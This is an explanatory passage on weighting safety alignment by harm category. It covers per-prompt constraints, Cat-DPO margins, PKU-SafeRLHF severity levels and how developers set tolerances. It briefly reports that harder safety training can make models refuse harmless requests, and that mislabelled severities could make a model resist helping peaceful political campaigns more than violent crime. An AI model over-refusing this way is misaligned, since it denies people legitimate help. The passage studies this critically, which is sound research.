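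Hounie and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests while staying close to a helpful but unsafe model. With a constraint on every prompt, the model refused all the held-out harmful prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. With a constraint on the average instead, its win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. They argue that a single multiplier penalises some inputs more than necessary and others too little. By the same reasoning, one multiplier per harm category should work better than one for all harms, but they didn't test categories in this experiment.

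*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) warns that training a model harder for safety can also make it refuse harmless requests. To counter this, Hounie and colleagues add another constraint, an upper limit on the probability of refusing a safe prompt.

### Cat-DPO's adaptive margins

*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each harm category a separate safety margin in the DPO loss during preference training. The margin tightens while the model still produces unsafe responses in that category and relaxes once the model has improved enough.

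An earlier method, SafeDPO, uses one margin for all harms. *BSO* (2026) explains that this margin affects only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and that it is a heuristic that doesn't follow from the method's objective. A margin $m$ typically changes the DPO loss to $-\log\sigma(d-m)$, where $d$ is how strongly the model has learned to favour the preferred response. At $d=2$, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 0.47 with a margin of 1.5, and the gradient is about three times as large. The model must therefore separate the two responses further before the pair stops having much effect on training. Raising the margin for one category doesn't require lowering it for another, as raising a mixture weight would.

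Yang and colleagues tested Cat-DPO on two language models against six other preference-training methods. They report better overall helpfulness and harmlessness, less variation in safety between categories, and a smaller gap between the safest and least safe categories. Overall harmlessness improved, so the gap didn't narrow merely because the safest categories got worse.

A smaller gap between categories isn't always better. A model with unsafe-response rates of 1% on weapons and 15% on insults has a wider gap than one with 10% on both, but most people would prefer the first model. Larger margins may also fail to make a model safer. When Hounie and colleagues doubled SafeDPO's margin from 5 to 10, the share of harmless responses rose from 45% to 47%, but the spread across runs was 20 to 30 points.

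### Turning severity labels into numbers

The severity labels in PKU-SafeRLHF could help a developer choose severity factors. Ji and colleagues labeled each unsafe question-answer pair with its harm categories and one of three severity levels.

| Level | Share of unsafe pairs (%) | Impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 13.5 | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, with no law broken | Simple personal measures |
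| Moderate | 72.5 | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death | Government or professional help |
| Severe | 14.0 | Large-scale casualties, economic losses or environmental damage | National or international resources |

Each pair has its own severity level because severity varies within a category. For cybercrime, examples of minor harm include online pranks, and examples of severe harm include hacking vital national infrastructure. Copyright has no severe level, and human trafficking has no minor level.

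To get a factor for a whole category, a developer could average over its failures:

$$s_g=\sum_k a_{gk}v_k,$$

where $a_{gk}$ is the share of category $g$'s failures at level $k$ and $v_k$ is the harm assigned to that level. The dataset can supply estimates of the shares, though a new model may fail in different ways. It has no values for $v_k$, because the levels give only an order.

Changing the values assigned to severity levels can reverse the ranking of categories. Suppose 80% of category A's failures are minor and 20% are severe, while all of category B's are moderate. If minor, moderate and severe failures have values of 1, 2 and 3, A has a factor of 1.4 and B has 2. With values of 1, 10 and 100, A has 20.8 and B has 10. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model to pick the less severe of two violations, which also ranks them without measuring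 how much worse one is than the other.

The moderate level is also broad. It covers a business facing a lawsuit over unlicensed music, long-term depression that could lead to suicide, and injuries that kill one person. Since nearly three quarters of the unsafe pairs are at this level, a single value for it would hide many of the differences that a severity factor is supposed to capture.

Automatic labels add further error. The classifier that Ji and colleagues trained finds 64% of severe pairs and 47% of minor ones. Missing a severe pair matters most when the developer gives the severe level a very high value.

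The three levels describe how bad the harm could be, but not how likely the response is to cause it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues used a four-level scale that combines the two, so a response with a moderate worst case can rate as low or high depending on how likely the harm is. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were in the top two levels, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The models differ in more than safety training, but the comparison shows a developer how serious the unsafe responses are, which a failure rate alone doesn't.

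### Who sets severities and tolerances

In practice, the model's developer or the dataset's designers usually make these choices. OpenAI writes a policy for each safety category that defines which outputs are acceptable, and uses it in both training and grading. Its policy on illicit behaviour used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. For a new training method, OpenAI changed the test to whether the response would make harm materially easier, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable. A change like this can alter a category's failure rate, and therefore its weight, even if the model stays the same.

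Ji and colleagues based their severity levels on film and game ratings, American emergency management and Anthropic's policy for managing risks from its models. Their examples contain political judgements. Organised, unauthorised protests of medium size count as moderate harm, the same level as an injury that kills one person, and organising a campaign for regional independence counts as severe. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to harmful content differs between regions. A developer who turned these labels into severity factors without reviewing them could train a model to guard more strongly against helping a peaceful independence movement than against helping someone commit a murder.
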